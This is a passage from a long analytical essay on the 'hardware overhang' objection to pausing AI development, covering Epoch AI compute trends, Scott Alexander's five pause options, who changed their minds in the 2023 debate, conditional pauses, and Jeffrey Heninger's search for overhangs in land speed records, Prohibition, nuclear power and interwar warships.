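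Neither rate can last very long. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales only if leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's AI compute. When Epoch AI examined the question in 2026, these laboratories did not yet use most of that compute, but Epoch AI expected that they might take a much larger share within a few years. If runs then grew only as fast as chip sales, a five-year pause would end in a 98-fold jump with full catch-up and a 10-fold jump with k = 0.5. This assumes that the pause doesn't change how many chips manufacturers make.

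Stein-Perlman's question about billion-dollar runs can also be partly answered. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about twelve times his figure for GPT-4, and an earlier projection had the largest runs passing a billion dollars by 2027. He was right that price was not the main obstacle, since Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. But he did not mention that laboratories would need their chips for other things, which was the main obstacle in 2025.

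Transformer's article that year, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI on why OpenAI had not trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Researchers also wanted to finish testing their methods before committing so much compute to one run.

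Laboratories could not get around a shortage of chips just by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. A large jump soon after a pause would therefore require data centres that developers had already built or could take over from other uses.

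A laboratory can increase its training compute very quickly once its data centre is in place. xAI trained Grok-2 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3, released some six months later, with 4.6 × 10²⁶. This fifteenfold increase far exceeds a doubling every six months and counts against the idea that laboratories cannot manage large steps in compute. However, Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which used less compute, and that some observers thought xAI had fallen behind on algorithms. xAI thus caught up in compute without gaining a comparable lead in performance, as Stein-Perlman's argument about learning would suggest. It also had rivals to learn from, which laboratories would not have if they had all been paused together.

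Stein-Perlman's doubling limit would have restrained very few developers in those years. It would have stood at about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP when xAI released Grok-3, which exceeded it. GPT-4.5 may also have exceeded it, since estimates of its training compute range from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the best models were far below the limit. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have raised compute to about 56 times GPT-4's. The models still improved, mainly through reasoning methods. This supports Stein-Perlman's view that progress continues under a high limit, but it also means that such a limit might delay powerful AI by less than the table suggests.

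Those years were also something like a voluntary pause in the size of training runs. Companies kept building data centres, so unused capacity grew relative to the runs, and Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that scaling "could come back with a vengeance". It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, the model scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That was four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, or between three and four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If GPT-6 did draw on the accumulated compute, the result was only a normal improvement. The comparison with a real pause is loose, because OpenAI kept releasing models, earning money from them and learning from each one in the meantime.

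## How participants and readers judged the September exchange

People who read only the summary of the debate, Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (October 2023), would have learned little about Stein-Perlman's doubts about catch-up. Alexander described the overhang as if laboratories would recover everything they had missed. During a six-month pause, hardware would improve at its usual speed and algorithms only slightly more slowly, and companies would then make all that progress in "one giant jump". He thought this made such a pause counterproductive. He praised Stein-Perlman's technical points but used them to discuss when to pause and for how long, not how big the jump would be.

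### How Alexander's five options fare

Alexander sorted the participants' positions into five groups:

- a Simple Pause, for six months or some other fixed time;
- a Surgical Pause, just before AI becomes dangerous;
- a Regulatory Pause, until regulators and the public are ready;
- a Total Stop, which in practice might last a few decades;
- No Pause.

He treated overhang as a reason against the Simple Pause and as one of the reasons for having no pause, but said little about how it affected the three options in between.

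His other main objection to the Simple Pause was that it would waste the lead of the United States over China, and of careful companies over careless ones. The two harms partly exclude each other, as they do in Barnett's case against the letter, because laboratories that catch up fully also regain their lead. A critic therefore can't simply add the harms together. This doesn't make a six-month pause attractive, and the organisers found nobody to defend one.

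The Surgical Pause would build up fairly little unused hardware but release it at the worst moment. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years, which would leave it a lead of about 53 minutes. Western laboratories would then resume at the edge of danger with two years of unused progress. With training runs growing fourfold a year, their first runs could be 4 to 16 times larger than before the pause, depending on how far they caught up. They would have no time to scale up gradually because the pause would have used up nearly the whole lead. If they paused for only one year, they could catch up over the second, with compute doubling twice as fast as normal. Alexander acknowledged that perhaps nobody would know when AI was about to become dangerous or how long the lead was, and reported that supporters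 wanted to be very conservative about both.

A Regulatory Pause ends separately for each model, when regulators approve it, and may never end. Alexander expected regulators to be far too cautious, as he thought they had been with nuclear power, medicines and housing in San Francisco. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission had stopped anyone from building plants. Both claims are overstated. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and many plants ordered before 1975 opened after that year. Still, if regulators hardly ever approve a larger model, a lot of hardware can accumulate without anyone using it for training. The overhang objection then depends on whether a government later abolishes or overrules the regulator, and Alexander thought heavy regulation tends to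 last.

Matthew Barnett disputed the comparison with housing in an email that Alexander printed. He argued that a country can restrict housing even if its neighbours don't, but a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if developers can train in Switzerland. Alexander answered that governments are surprisingly good at stopping things just by making them annoying. He suggested that perhaps they could slow both hardware and algorithms so much that nobody would ever train dangerous AI on a laptop. He thought this would be surprising, but more likely than a global police state. The slowdown would also leave little overhang, because chips would no longer improve quickly.

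Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* (2023) was Alexander's example of the case for a Total Stop. Bensinger wrote that researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and would have very little time to find out between its arrival and its spread. Alexander thought the main difficulty with a stop was enforcement, because chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous system on almost any computer. He tried an online tool for forecasting the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and found that severely limiting everyone's computing power could delay it from 2040 to 2070 at the latest. If chips kept improving at Belrose's rate for those thirty years and the stop then collapsed, it would release a roughly 4,100-fold (2¹²) improvement, a larger overhang than any other option on the list risks.

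Alexander was willing to consider a Regulatory or Surgical Pause, either a strong one if many countries joined or a weaker one that would not make the West fall behind if they didn't. Overhang seems to have had little influence on his view. He thought there was about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a more than 50% chance that without AI, civilisation would be dead or in steep decline within a century, so he favoured short pauses over permanent ones. He called it silly to worry about world dictatorship, the harm Belrose had ranked first, because when global treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work. He had also asked a handful of alignment researchers whether they needed stronger models, and they told him they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. He wanted a proper survey because so much depended on the answer.

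### Who changed their minds

David Manheim gave the fullest account of how the debate had changed his views. He published it on 22 September in *How could a moratorium fail?*, and Alexander quoted it at length. Gerald Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than the history of nuclear weapons had suggested to him, but not that it would take a series of wildly improbable events. Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and had made a naive fixed-length pause seem more plausible to him. Manheim agreed with Barnett, against Bensinger, about how bad such a pause might be. He still did not believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

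These changes made the overhang objection more relevant to Manheim, who had already accepted that a sudden end to a pause would be dangerous.

Belrose had also persuaded him that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. This encouraged him, because he expected more evidence to arrive, and people who followed it honestly should eventually agree. He was only partly right in the case of overhang. Anyone can observe how fast chips improve and how quickly laboratories enlarge their training runs, but only an actual long pause would directly show how much of the missed progress laboratories recover afterward.

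Some readers moved in Belrose's direction. Chris Leong had become more pessimistic about a pause because it might lose time near the end, and he also worried that developers would work around the rules. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Arthur Conmy wrote that the essay had made him "noticeably more pessimistic about a pause going well". Neither accepted all of Belrose's optimism about alignment. Conmy thought success with GPT-4 was weak evidence about systems that outperform the people checking them. So Belrose could persuade readers about the dangers of a pause even when they did not think alignment was easy. Leong's concern about time is close to the overhang objection, but Conmy mentioned only the downsides in general, so overhang may not have been what moved him.

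The anonymous researcher from a major AI laboratory endorsed the objection more directly, weakly agreeing with Belrose that an unconditional pause would be bad because it would create overhangs and favour less cautious developers. But the researcher didn't see why optimism about alignment mattered, since pausing could lead to a better outcome than not pausing whether alignment was easy or hard.

### Whether overhang was Belrose's real reason

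Stein-Perlman was unsure whether overhang was Belrose's "true rejection", meaning that she would change her mind if someone refuted it. Stein-Perlman argued that if she opposed a pause mainly because it might end in a jump in capabilities, she should look for ways to slow AI without causing such a jump. Stein-Perlman's suggestions included keeping capabilities research and model weights private, regulating models according to tests for dangerous capabilities, and denying computing power to rival countries.

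Belrose accepted the tests and did not rule out slowing other countries. She partly disagreed about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. She thought publishing them might reduce the risk of a runaway takeoff, because more people would have capable systems. She also favoured open source on principle, a reason unrelated to fears of sudden jumps.

A commenter called titotal objected to the whole line of questioning, arguing that if Belrose believed a pause would bring catastrophe closer, she had no more reason to improve its design than to suggest a better bomb. Titotal added that questions about someone's mood could pressure people into taking one side. Steven Byrnes found Belrose's attitude consistent, since she thought alignment was going well and would not be desperate for extra time. Stein-Perlman replied that it would be "odd and annoying" if she had discussed overhang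 in such detail when it wasn't a crux.

Belrose meant each of her reasons to be sufficient by itself, so refuting one did not refute her conclusion, and none looked like a crux. Critics therefore could not change her mind by answering the part of her case that was easiest to test, though this is not evidence that she was insincere.

### What the votes show

Readers of the forum can vote posts and comments up or down. A mirror of the site has these totals for Belrose's essay and some of the replies:

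| Post or comment | Date in September 2023 | Net votes |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose's essay | 16 | +141 |
| Manheim's charge that she attacked a straw man | 17 | +71 |
| Daniel Filan's defence of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | 16 | +71 |
| Stein-Perlman on Belrose's "true rejection" | 16 | +44 |
| Stein-Perlman on high ceilings and other drawbacks of a pause | 16 | +30 |
| Stein-Perlman on overhang and catch-up | 16 | +17 |
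| Gideon Futerman on whether her forecasts fit together | 16 | +6 |
| Greg Colbourn on hardware and indefinite pauses | 22 | +5 |

On these figures, the reply that nobody was proposing such a pause received about four times as many votes as the reply that laboratories would not fully catch up. But Colbourn made much the same point as Manheim and received one-fourteenth as many votes. He wrote five days later, when fewer people were probably still reading. Filan's comment, about whether Belrose had described a book fairly, received as many votes as Manheim's.

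Stein-Perlman's two comments are a better comparison because the same person posted both within about a minute. The one questioning Belrose's reasons ranked first in votes, well ahead of the technical one on overhang. Stein-Perlman was unhappy about this and added a note that the technical discussion was generally more productive. Readers may have found motives easier to judge than the economics of training runs. Early votes also tend to move a comment higher on the page, where more people see it and vote on it.

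An upvote doesn't necessarily mean the reader agreed with the essay, either. The forum lets readers register disagreement separately, and Thomas Kwa upvoted the essay while rejecting some of its claims. Readers who did agree may have been voting for its long argument that alignment is easier than people think. The technical reply also went beyond catch-up, comparing the value of time now with the value of time near the end.

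Holly Elmore's case for taking AI safety to the public, which supported pause advocacy, has 263 votes on the EA Forum's list of debate posts, nearly twice as many as Belrose's essay. An older copy of the list gives Elmore's post 251, so the totals kept changing after the debate and don't show opinion in 2023 alone. Belrose's essay drew far more discussion, with 167 comments to Elmore's 58, but the votes don't suggest that it turned the forum against a pause.

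### Pausing later instead of now

*Aim for conditional pauses*, which the anonymous researcher posted on 25 September, proposed a version of a pause that dealt with part of the objection. It has 100 votes on the forum's list. Developers would keep training stronger models until one reached a set level of danger in standard tests, with some room for error. They could continue only after providing enough evidence that the danger would not arise. One possible test was whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer might have to stop if its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

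Under a conditional pause, no overhang builds up before a model reaches the danger level, and safety researchers get stronger models to study in the meantime. The researcher admitted that progress could still speed up after such a pause, but thought this less bad than carrying on with a model that looked very dangerous. The overhang objection would also be weaker than it is against an immediate pause, because AI progress would be slower by then, the pause would be temporary, and its broader support would make it easier to enforce on everyone.

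The first of these reasons has not held up so far, since Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise faster in 2024. The second is in tension with another advantage the researcher claimed, that people would become more willing to pause as evidence of danger accumulated. That willingness would probably make the pause last longer, and a longer pause leaves more unused hardware. A better defence is that each developer would have to make its own case for restarting, so developers would be less likely to restart all at once.

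One commenter raised a problem with what happens after a model fails. Suppose regulators then ban any training run with more than a fifth of that model's compute. Better algorithms would soon allow another laboratory to reach the same capabilities within the limit. If efficiency improves threefold a year, which is only an illustration, this takes

ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

Regulators would have to lower the limit again, and a falling limit leaves a larger overhang than a fixed one if it suddenly collapses.

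Before the debate began, another reader had argued that testing and pausing differed mainly in timing. If tests found danger, laboratories and governments would still need to agree on a pause, prevent leaks and win public support, and the reader thought it unwise to start that work at the last moment. A respondent who was sceptical of much AI regulation replied that test results could persuade people like him, though abstract warnings had not.

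Manheim made a similar point about time, replying to the researcher that treaties take years to negotiate. He therefore wanted to push for action immediately, and he could accept a conditional rule as part of it. They disagreed about what to do until the rule was ready. Manheim wanted a ban on very large models because he thought nobody could write a clear test for when the risk was too high. The researcher answered that a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 was itself such a test and would win much less support.

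Aaron Scher questioned the value of delay in *It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better*, published on 23 September. A few days earlier, Nick Laing had asked him whether a global halt wouldn't give humanity free extra time. Scher replied that extra years before transformative AI mattered mainly through their effect on existential risk, which he put at about a 40% chance of doom. He argued that the future could contain vastly more good lives than the present, and that the present world might do more harm than good once animal suffering was counted. On his view, the peaceful years of a pause would count for almost nothing if it ended in a dangerous jump. People who value those years for their own sake can accept a larger overhang.

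In October, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger wrote about responsible scaling policies, which apply the idea of a conditional pause within a company. A laboratory commits in advance to run tests and to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. Karnofsky's preferred global halt would also have covered hardware, but a laboratory that pauses under its own policy can't stop chipmakers or competitors. If its competitors continue, the laboratory may lose its lead, but there may be little jump in AI capabilities worldwide when it restarts. If all the laboratories pause at about the same time, the overhang problem returns.

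Some supporters of a later pause gave reasons that had nothing to do with hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had not signed the March letter, later argued that a pause would achieve much more near the point of danger, and that a voluntary early pause might use up the chance for a later one. Elmore rejected this in a forum exchange, writing that people had to start asking for a pause now to get one at any time, and that the idea would become more popular as they got used to it. The anonymous researcher had been glad that Elmore acknowledged overhang during the debate, but by this time Elmore grouped it with arguments that she thought came mostly from apologists for the AI industry. That suspicion fits Sam Altman more easily than Belrose or Stein-Perlman, neither of whom worked for a leading AI company.

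## December 2023: the search for overhangs in other technologies

The histories of other technologies that stopped and restarted might show how far laboratories would catch up after a pause. Stein-Perlman had doubted in his September post for AI Impacts that a great example existed. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger still looked for one, and summarised his findings as "No" in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which AI Impacts published on 14 December 2023.

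### What Heninger looked for

Heninger started from an extreme case in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving, and then ends completely. He asked whether any other technology had fully caught up after a similar pause.

To compare AI with other technologies, Heninger treated chips as one example of an important input, like engines for vehicles or steel for large structures. Engineers can improve a technology by changing its design or by using a better input, which in AI correspond to algorithmic and hardware progress. He defined "progress" loosely, as lower cost, higher output or better performance, to include as many candidates as possible. But he required the pause to have an external cause, such as a law or a war. A pause that begins because the engineering has become harder, and ends when somebody solves the problem, is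 poor evidence about what happens when a government lifts a ban.

Heninger used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of them tracking record performance. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he tried to work out its cause. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

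AI Impacts had compiled its case studies to find sudden jumps, so this part of the search should have been more likely than most to find an overhang. But a search for a full return to trend can easily miss partial catch-up, which is what Stein-Perlman expected. A technology that quickly recovers a quarter of its lost progress looks much like one that resumes without catching up. Heninger also didn't report how many of the several hundred graphs contained a pause with an outside cause, so it's unclear how many of them tested the objection.

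### Land speed records

The closest match was the land speed record. In August 1939 the British driver John Cobb reached about 369 miles per hour (mph). He raised the record to 394 mph in 1947, but nobody improved on it significantly until 1963, when the American Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 mph. Drivers then broke the record repeatedly, and by November 1965 Breedlove had reached 601 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, one of the 21 case studies, puts the rate of progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car of 1964 and 164 mph a year just after it.

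Heninger thought the cause fitted the overhang objection. The Second World War shifted industry to more urgent work, while engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Once drivers had them, progress was extremely fast.

The catch-up was incomplete, though. A straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939 rises by about 13.6 mph a year. Just before Breedlove's 1963 run, the record was about 300 mph below that line, and at the end of 1965 it was still about 125 mph below. Drivers had recovered a little over half of the missed progress, so the case falls between full catch-up and a return to the earlier rate of progress with no catch-up. Progress then stalled again, and the record rose by only about 30 mph over the next 18 years.

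Heninger gave this example little weight because few people had much at stake in the record. Even the most expensive cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, he argued, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother. His point is reasonable for racing but doesn't apply well to a ban on AI. Drivers left jet engines unused partly because few had the money or the interest, whereas laboratories under a ban would leave chips unused because the law required it, however much they wanted to use them.

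The sport's rules also make the case slightly more like a ban. From 1924, an official car record required an engine that drove the wheels, and Breedlove's jet engine did not. In December 1964, the sport's governing bodies finally agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. But drivers had set several jet-powered marks by then, so the rule can't have held them back very much.

The same series of records also includes an earlier pause with no catch-up. The record hardly moved between 1909 and 1922, a period that includes the First World War, and Heninger found similar growth before and after. Yet aircraft engines had improved enormously during the war, and many of the record-breaking cars of the 1920s used them. Much better engines were also available after the later pause, when the record made up about half of what it had missed.

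### Pauses with technical causes

The graph for optical cables was most like the one Heninger had in mind. Engineers measure these cables by multiplying the amount of data they carry by the distance they carry it. This figure followed a clear trend, stopped rising for a while, and then rapidly returned to the trend, where it stayed for at least another decade.

The pause had a technical cause, however. Each generation of cable improves quickly at first and then levels off, so the long-term trend is a series of S-shaped curves. Most new generations needed one major design change. The fourth needed three changes that worked only in combination, so it came late and brought a larger improvement than the others. Record energies in particle accelerators also followed three S-shaped curves between about 1930 and 2010. Gains from each type of accelerator shrank until somebody invented a better one.

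Heninger excluded both cases. One reader objected that growth after an obstacle disappears should work the same way whether the obstacle was regulatory or technical. Another replied that a series of S-shaped curves can look like a pause followed by catch-up but comes from a different mechanism. The exclusion seems right. Cable engineers spent the flat years working on the next generation, and that work produced the later jump. Under the total ban Heninger imagined, AI researchers would have to stop that kind of work, and only their inputs would improve.

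### Prohibition and nuclear power

Heninger found one well-known ban that a government had completely reversed, the United States' prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved a great deal in those years, and producers in other countries kept making alcohol and probably became more efficient. American producers might therefore have been able to make alcohol much more cheaply in 1934 than in 1919.

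He could not find out whether they did. Before Prohibition, officials recorded the prices of particular drinks. Afterwards they mostly recorded total spending and total production, so the figures are hard to compare. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in cost. This is weak evidence, because the Depression, new taxes and changed habits could also have reduced drinking. Alcohol was also an old product whose cost fell slowly, so even if the cost had fully caught up after 13 years, the drop might have been too small to notice.

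Restrictions on nuclear power are still in place, so it is an example of what people expect to happen if restrictions are lifted. In the 1960s, American plants were getting steadily cheaper to build. Safety rules then became stricter and costs rose dramatically. Supporters of nuclear power say that more reasonable rules could cut construction costs to a tenth, back to their 1960s level. Heninger extended the 1963–1966 trend to 2023 and found that full catch-up would make plants about a million times cheaper than they are, which nobody predicts.

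Heninger admitted that the old trend probably would not have lasted that long. Three years of data is very little to support a projection of nearly sixty years, and no design can cost less than its steel and concrete. The example is a good reason to be wary of extending any trend through a long pause, including Belrose's figures for twenty years of cheaper chips, but it is less useful for a pause of a few years.

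Some readers thought nuclear power was in fact an overhang. One argued that engineers had developed several generations of better reactors that almost nobody had built. In this reader's view, the industry had lost its workers, mines and factories, so if governments relaxed the rules it would grow slowly at first and then faster, with some catch-up. That slow start matters for AI safety because it would give people time to see the faster growth coming.

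### Why overhangs might be rare

Heninger offered three explanations for the lack of examples and described them as more speculative than the search itself.

His main argument was that temporary bans tend to last. Legislators pass new rules in response to problems but have less reason to repeal old ones. The coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, while the industry has lost money and influence. Even a party that wins elections on a promise of repeal may fail, as the Republicans did with Barack Obama's health care law. And when a ban does end, some restrictions usually remain. Barnett had cited the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research as an example of a moratorium that ended quickly, but strict guidelines from a conference at Asilomar replaced it the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

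Heninger cited a study by Zach Freitas-Groff as evidence of persistence, but it supports his argument less than he suggested. The study looked at policies that American states had adopted or rejected by narrow votes. The chance that such a policy was still in effect fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off, so most of the policies did not last.

More importantly, this explanation is only about whether a ban would end suddenly, so it could fully account for the lack of historical examples even if every sudden end to a ban led to rapid catch-up.

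Heninger's second explanation was that a ban drives away money and people. New technologies often make no profit and depend on investors who believe in their future. Even a temporary ban gives investors and other countries reason to doubt that the technology will be the next big thing. Venture capital might return quickly when the ban ends. Rebuilding the skilled workforce would take longer, since students would have chosen other subjects and experienced staff would have changed careers.

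This is relevant to catch-up, and it fits Stein-Perlman's point that AI progress brings in the money and talent for more progress. But a ban's effect on investment would depend on the reason for it. If governments stopped AI development because the systems were becoming too powerful, investors would be unlikely to conclude that AI had no future, and some might buy chips and wait for the ban to end.

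The third explanation was that an industry buys less of its input while it is paused. Very fast cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving jets regardless of what racing drivers did. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Heninger therefore expected a ban on AI to slow the improvement of both, which would leave less unused progress when the ban ended. A commenter on a later post, *against argument from overhang risk*, rejected this reasoning because chips have many buyers besides the laboratories that train the largest models.

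Heninger's one-word summary was "No", but his conclusion was more careful. He thought hardware overhang was worth considering as "something bad and plausible", but wrote that "we should not treat overhang as the default or most likely future" after a temporary pause in AI development. He thought progress was more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all. One reader was puzzled by the "No", given the land speed records, and would have preferred a summary saying that no case matched and one barely did. Heninger told another doubtful reader that he had described only the cases that looked somewhat like overhang and had left out the hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it.

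### Warships after the naval treaties

Heninger asked readers for examples he had missed, and one commenter suggested the naval treaties between the world wars. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets and largely stop building battleships for ten years. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt by five years. Japan then withdrew, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

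The commenter argued that American shipbuilding afterwards looked like an overhang. Engineers had greatly improved aircraft while the limits were in force, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. Counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the commenter found that the American carrier fleet grew about 8.4-fold, from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945. Japanese commanders could not adapt their plans to a fleet that grew so fast.

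The commenter expected something similar after an AI pause. Companies would keep designing specialised chips and learning to combine small models into larger systems, and these improvements would all take effect at once when the limit ended. A war would probably end it, so countries would also be working as hard as they could. The commenter added that an overhang only requires unusually fast progress just after the pause. AI doesn't have to reach the level it would have reached without one.

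Heninger had not considered this case, so he looked into it. He found a dataset of naval tonnage for 1865 to 2011 that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but no other great power. American tonnage in these figures rose about 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945. He then talked to Bean, who writes the naval history blog Naval Gazing, and concluded that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with support ships, and active ships with ships in reserve. Some dates were plainly wrong, and some figures seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger thought no dataset for the period was accurate enough for his purpose, even to within a factor of two.

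He probably used the dataset that Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, since the years match. They set out to count only active ships with their own weapons. For 1906 to 1946, they included every carrier and submarine, but other warships only if they met minimum standards for size and armament. These rules should have prevented some of the problems, so if Bean was right, the errors came from how Crisher and Souva applied them. They also changed the rules from 1947, which makes it risky to compare wartime fleets with later ones. An updated version, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), extends the figures to 2025 and adds 20 variables, so researchers could try the comparison again if the older entries are now accurate.

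Better figures would not show what caused the growth. Heninger thought a country's naval tonnage mostly reflects how threatened it feels and therefore how much it spends. Bean similarly told the commenter that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the treaties or the war it would have had no more than thirty large ones in 1945. Bean had already written in Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) that fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties, because the American and British governments would not have tolerated another arms race. If so, there was little missed growth to make up after the treaties ended.

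The timing supports Bean. If the treaties had been holding back a surge in shipbuilding, it should have begun in 1937. Congress instead approved a 20% increase in the navy in 1938, in response to Japan's invasion of China, and a 70% increase in July 1940, a month after France fell. The treaties also left much shipbuilding unrestricted. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Washington treaty moved competition to heavy cruisers and submarines, which made the ten-year holiday "a fiction". Shipyards therefore kept skills they would have lost under a complete ban.

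Even so, the case is a useful warning, because Japan faced the same fleet whatever had caused its growth. If a war ended an AI pause, governments would have both better chips and a strong reason to spend without limit, and again nobody could separate the two effects.

### Compute as the bottleneck

A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected to the comparison itself. The reader argued that most technologies are limited by research into the technology, which a pause stops, but AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI were paused. In that case, we would expect other technologies not to have overhangs, and their absence would be only weak evidence about AI.

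A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a technology normally improves by an amount r each year through its own research and by an amount c through better or more plentiful inputs. A ban of T years stops the research but not the inputs. When it ends, the technology immediately gains cT of the (r + c)T it missed, so the share recovered is

k = c / (r + c)

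The value of k is close to 0 for a technology that depends mostly on its own research, so progress simply resumes, and close to 1 for one that depends mostly on its inputs. The jet cars fit this reasoning because their speed depended largely on the engine. However, the drivers of the 1920s also had better engines and did not catch up.

For AI the answer depends on which inputs keep growing. Suppose that training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined growth in effective compute of 15 times. Growth of this kind multiplies, so the shares come from logarithms:

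| What continues during the ban | Share of missed progress recovered |
|---|---|
| Only cheaper chips, at Belrose's rate of 1.32 times a year | ln 1.32 / ln 15 ≈ 0.10 |
| All growth in available training compute, at 5 times a year | ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 |
| Growth in compute and research on algorithms | 1 |

Cheaper chips are the part of the objection that seems hardest to dispute, but alone they would recover only about a tenth of the missed progress. Recovering much more would require companies to keep buying chips and building data centres during the ban, or researchers to keep improving algorithms. Both are likely under a limited pause on large training runs and much less likely under the complete ban Heninger described. The model's estimates also depend on developers being able to use the extra compute well straight away, which Stein-Perlman doubted.

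Another commenter thought comparisons with jet cars were unnecessary because the history of deep learning already contained overhangs. Researchers with new hardware had often beaten the previous best results quickly, just by running algorithms that the old hardware could not handle. This is more relevant evidence than the examples of cars or ships, and it supports the idea that compute has often been the limit. But the commenter gave no figures, and the researchers in those cases had been working continuously rather than returning to the field after several years away.

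### What missing precedents can show

The cases differ in whether they meet the conditions of the objection:

| Case | Outside cause? | Did the restriction fully end? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, 1939–1963 | Yes, war | Yes, though the pause outlasted the war | Recovery of a little over half the missed progress |
| Land speed records, 1909–1922 | Partly, war from 1914 | Yes | Growth at a similar rate |
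| Optical cables | No | Does not apply | Return to trend |
| Particle accelerators | No | Does not apply | Rapid growth with each new design |
| Prohibition | Yes, law | Yes | Unknown, for lack of cost data |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, voluntary halt | No | Research under stricter rules |
| Nuclear power | Yes, regulation | No | Costs stayed high |
| US warships | Yes, treaty | Yes | Very rapid growth, during a war |

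Only the two pauses in land speed records come close to meeting the conditions and have usable data. Records partly caught up after one pause and not at all after the other. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, but they fit Stein-Perlman's guess that the truth lies between his two models.

With so few cases, even a search that found no catch-up would be weak evidence against the objection. If a share p of all such pauses ended in rapid catch-up, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one half, that chance would be one in eight for three clean cases and about one in a million for twenty, so twenty cases would make Heninger's "No" very strong evidence. He did write that many of his graphs contained pauses followed by similar or slower growth. Counting how many of those pauses had outside causes, and in how many the inputs had kept improving, would test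 the objection better than any of the cases he described.

Governments rarely reverse bans fully, which suggests that an AI pause might never end suddenly. That is a good reason not to treat overhang as the default. But it is evidence about politics, and it gives much less support to Heninger's further claim that progress would resume at a similar or slower rate once the ban was gone. The commenter who proposed the warships drew the same distinction, and thought an overhang very likely if a pause happened but a pause very unlikely.

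AI may also be too different from past technologies for them to be a good guide. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that governments have little history of regulating technologies that could raise economic output tenfold, because few if any have existed. With that much to gain, governments would be under unusual pressure to lift a ban, and investors and researchers would have an unusually strong reason to return. Both would make AI more prone to overhang than Heninger's examples.

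One reader suggested checking whether output of a product suddenly rises after important patents on one of its inputs expire and the input's price drops quickly. Such cases should be much more common than reversed bans. They would show how quickly an industry can use a sudden supply of cheap inputs. But the industry's companies would have kept their staff and customers throughout, so the results would probably overstate how well AI laboratories could catch up after a long halt.

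## From 2024: the argument that demand for AI drives chip supply

Jeffrey Heninger had suggested that chips would improve more slowly during a ban on AI, because AI developers buy so many of them. From 2024 other writers used this point to attack the first premise of the overhang objection. If AI companies pay for much of the growth in computing power, continuing AI development may build up more hardware than a pause would. Sam Altman's attempt to finance chip factories made the dispute public, because he had given overhang as a reason to reach AGI soon.

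### Altman's chip plans

In January 2024 Altman was raising money for a network of factories to make AI chips. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, reported that he expected a chip shortage to last well into the future. The venture was code-named Tigris, according to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions*. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising as much as $7 trillion.

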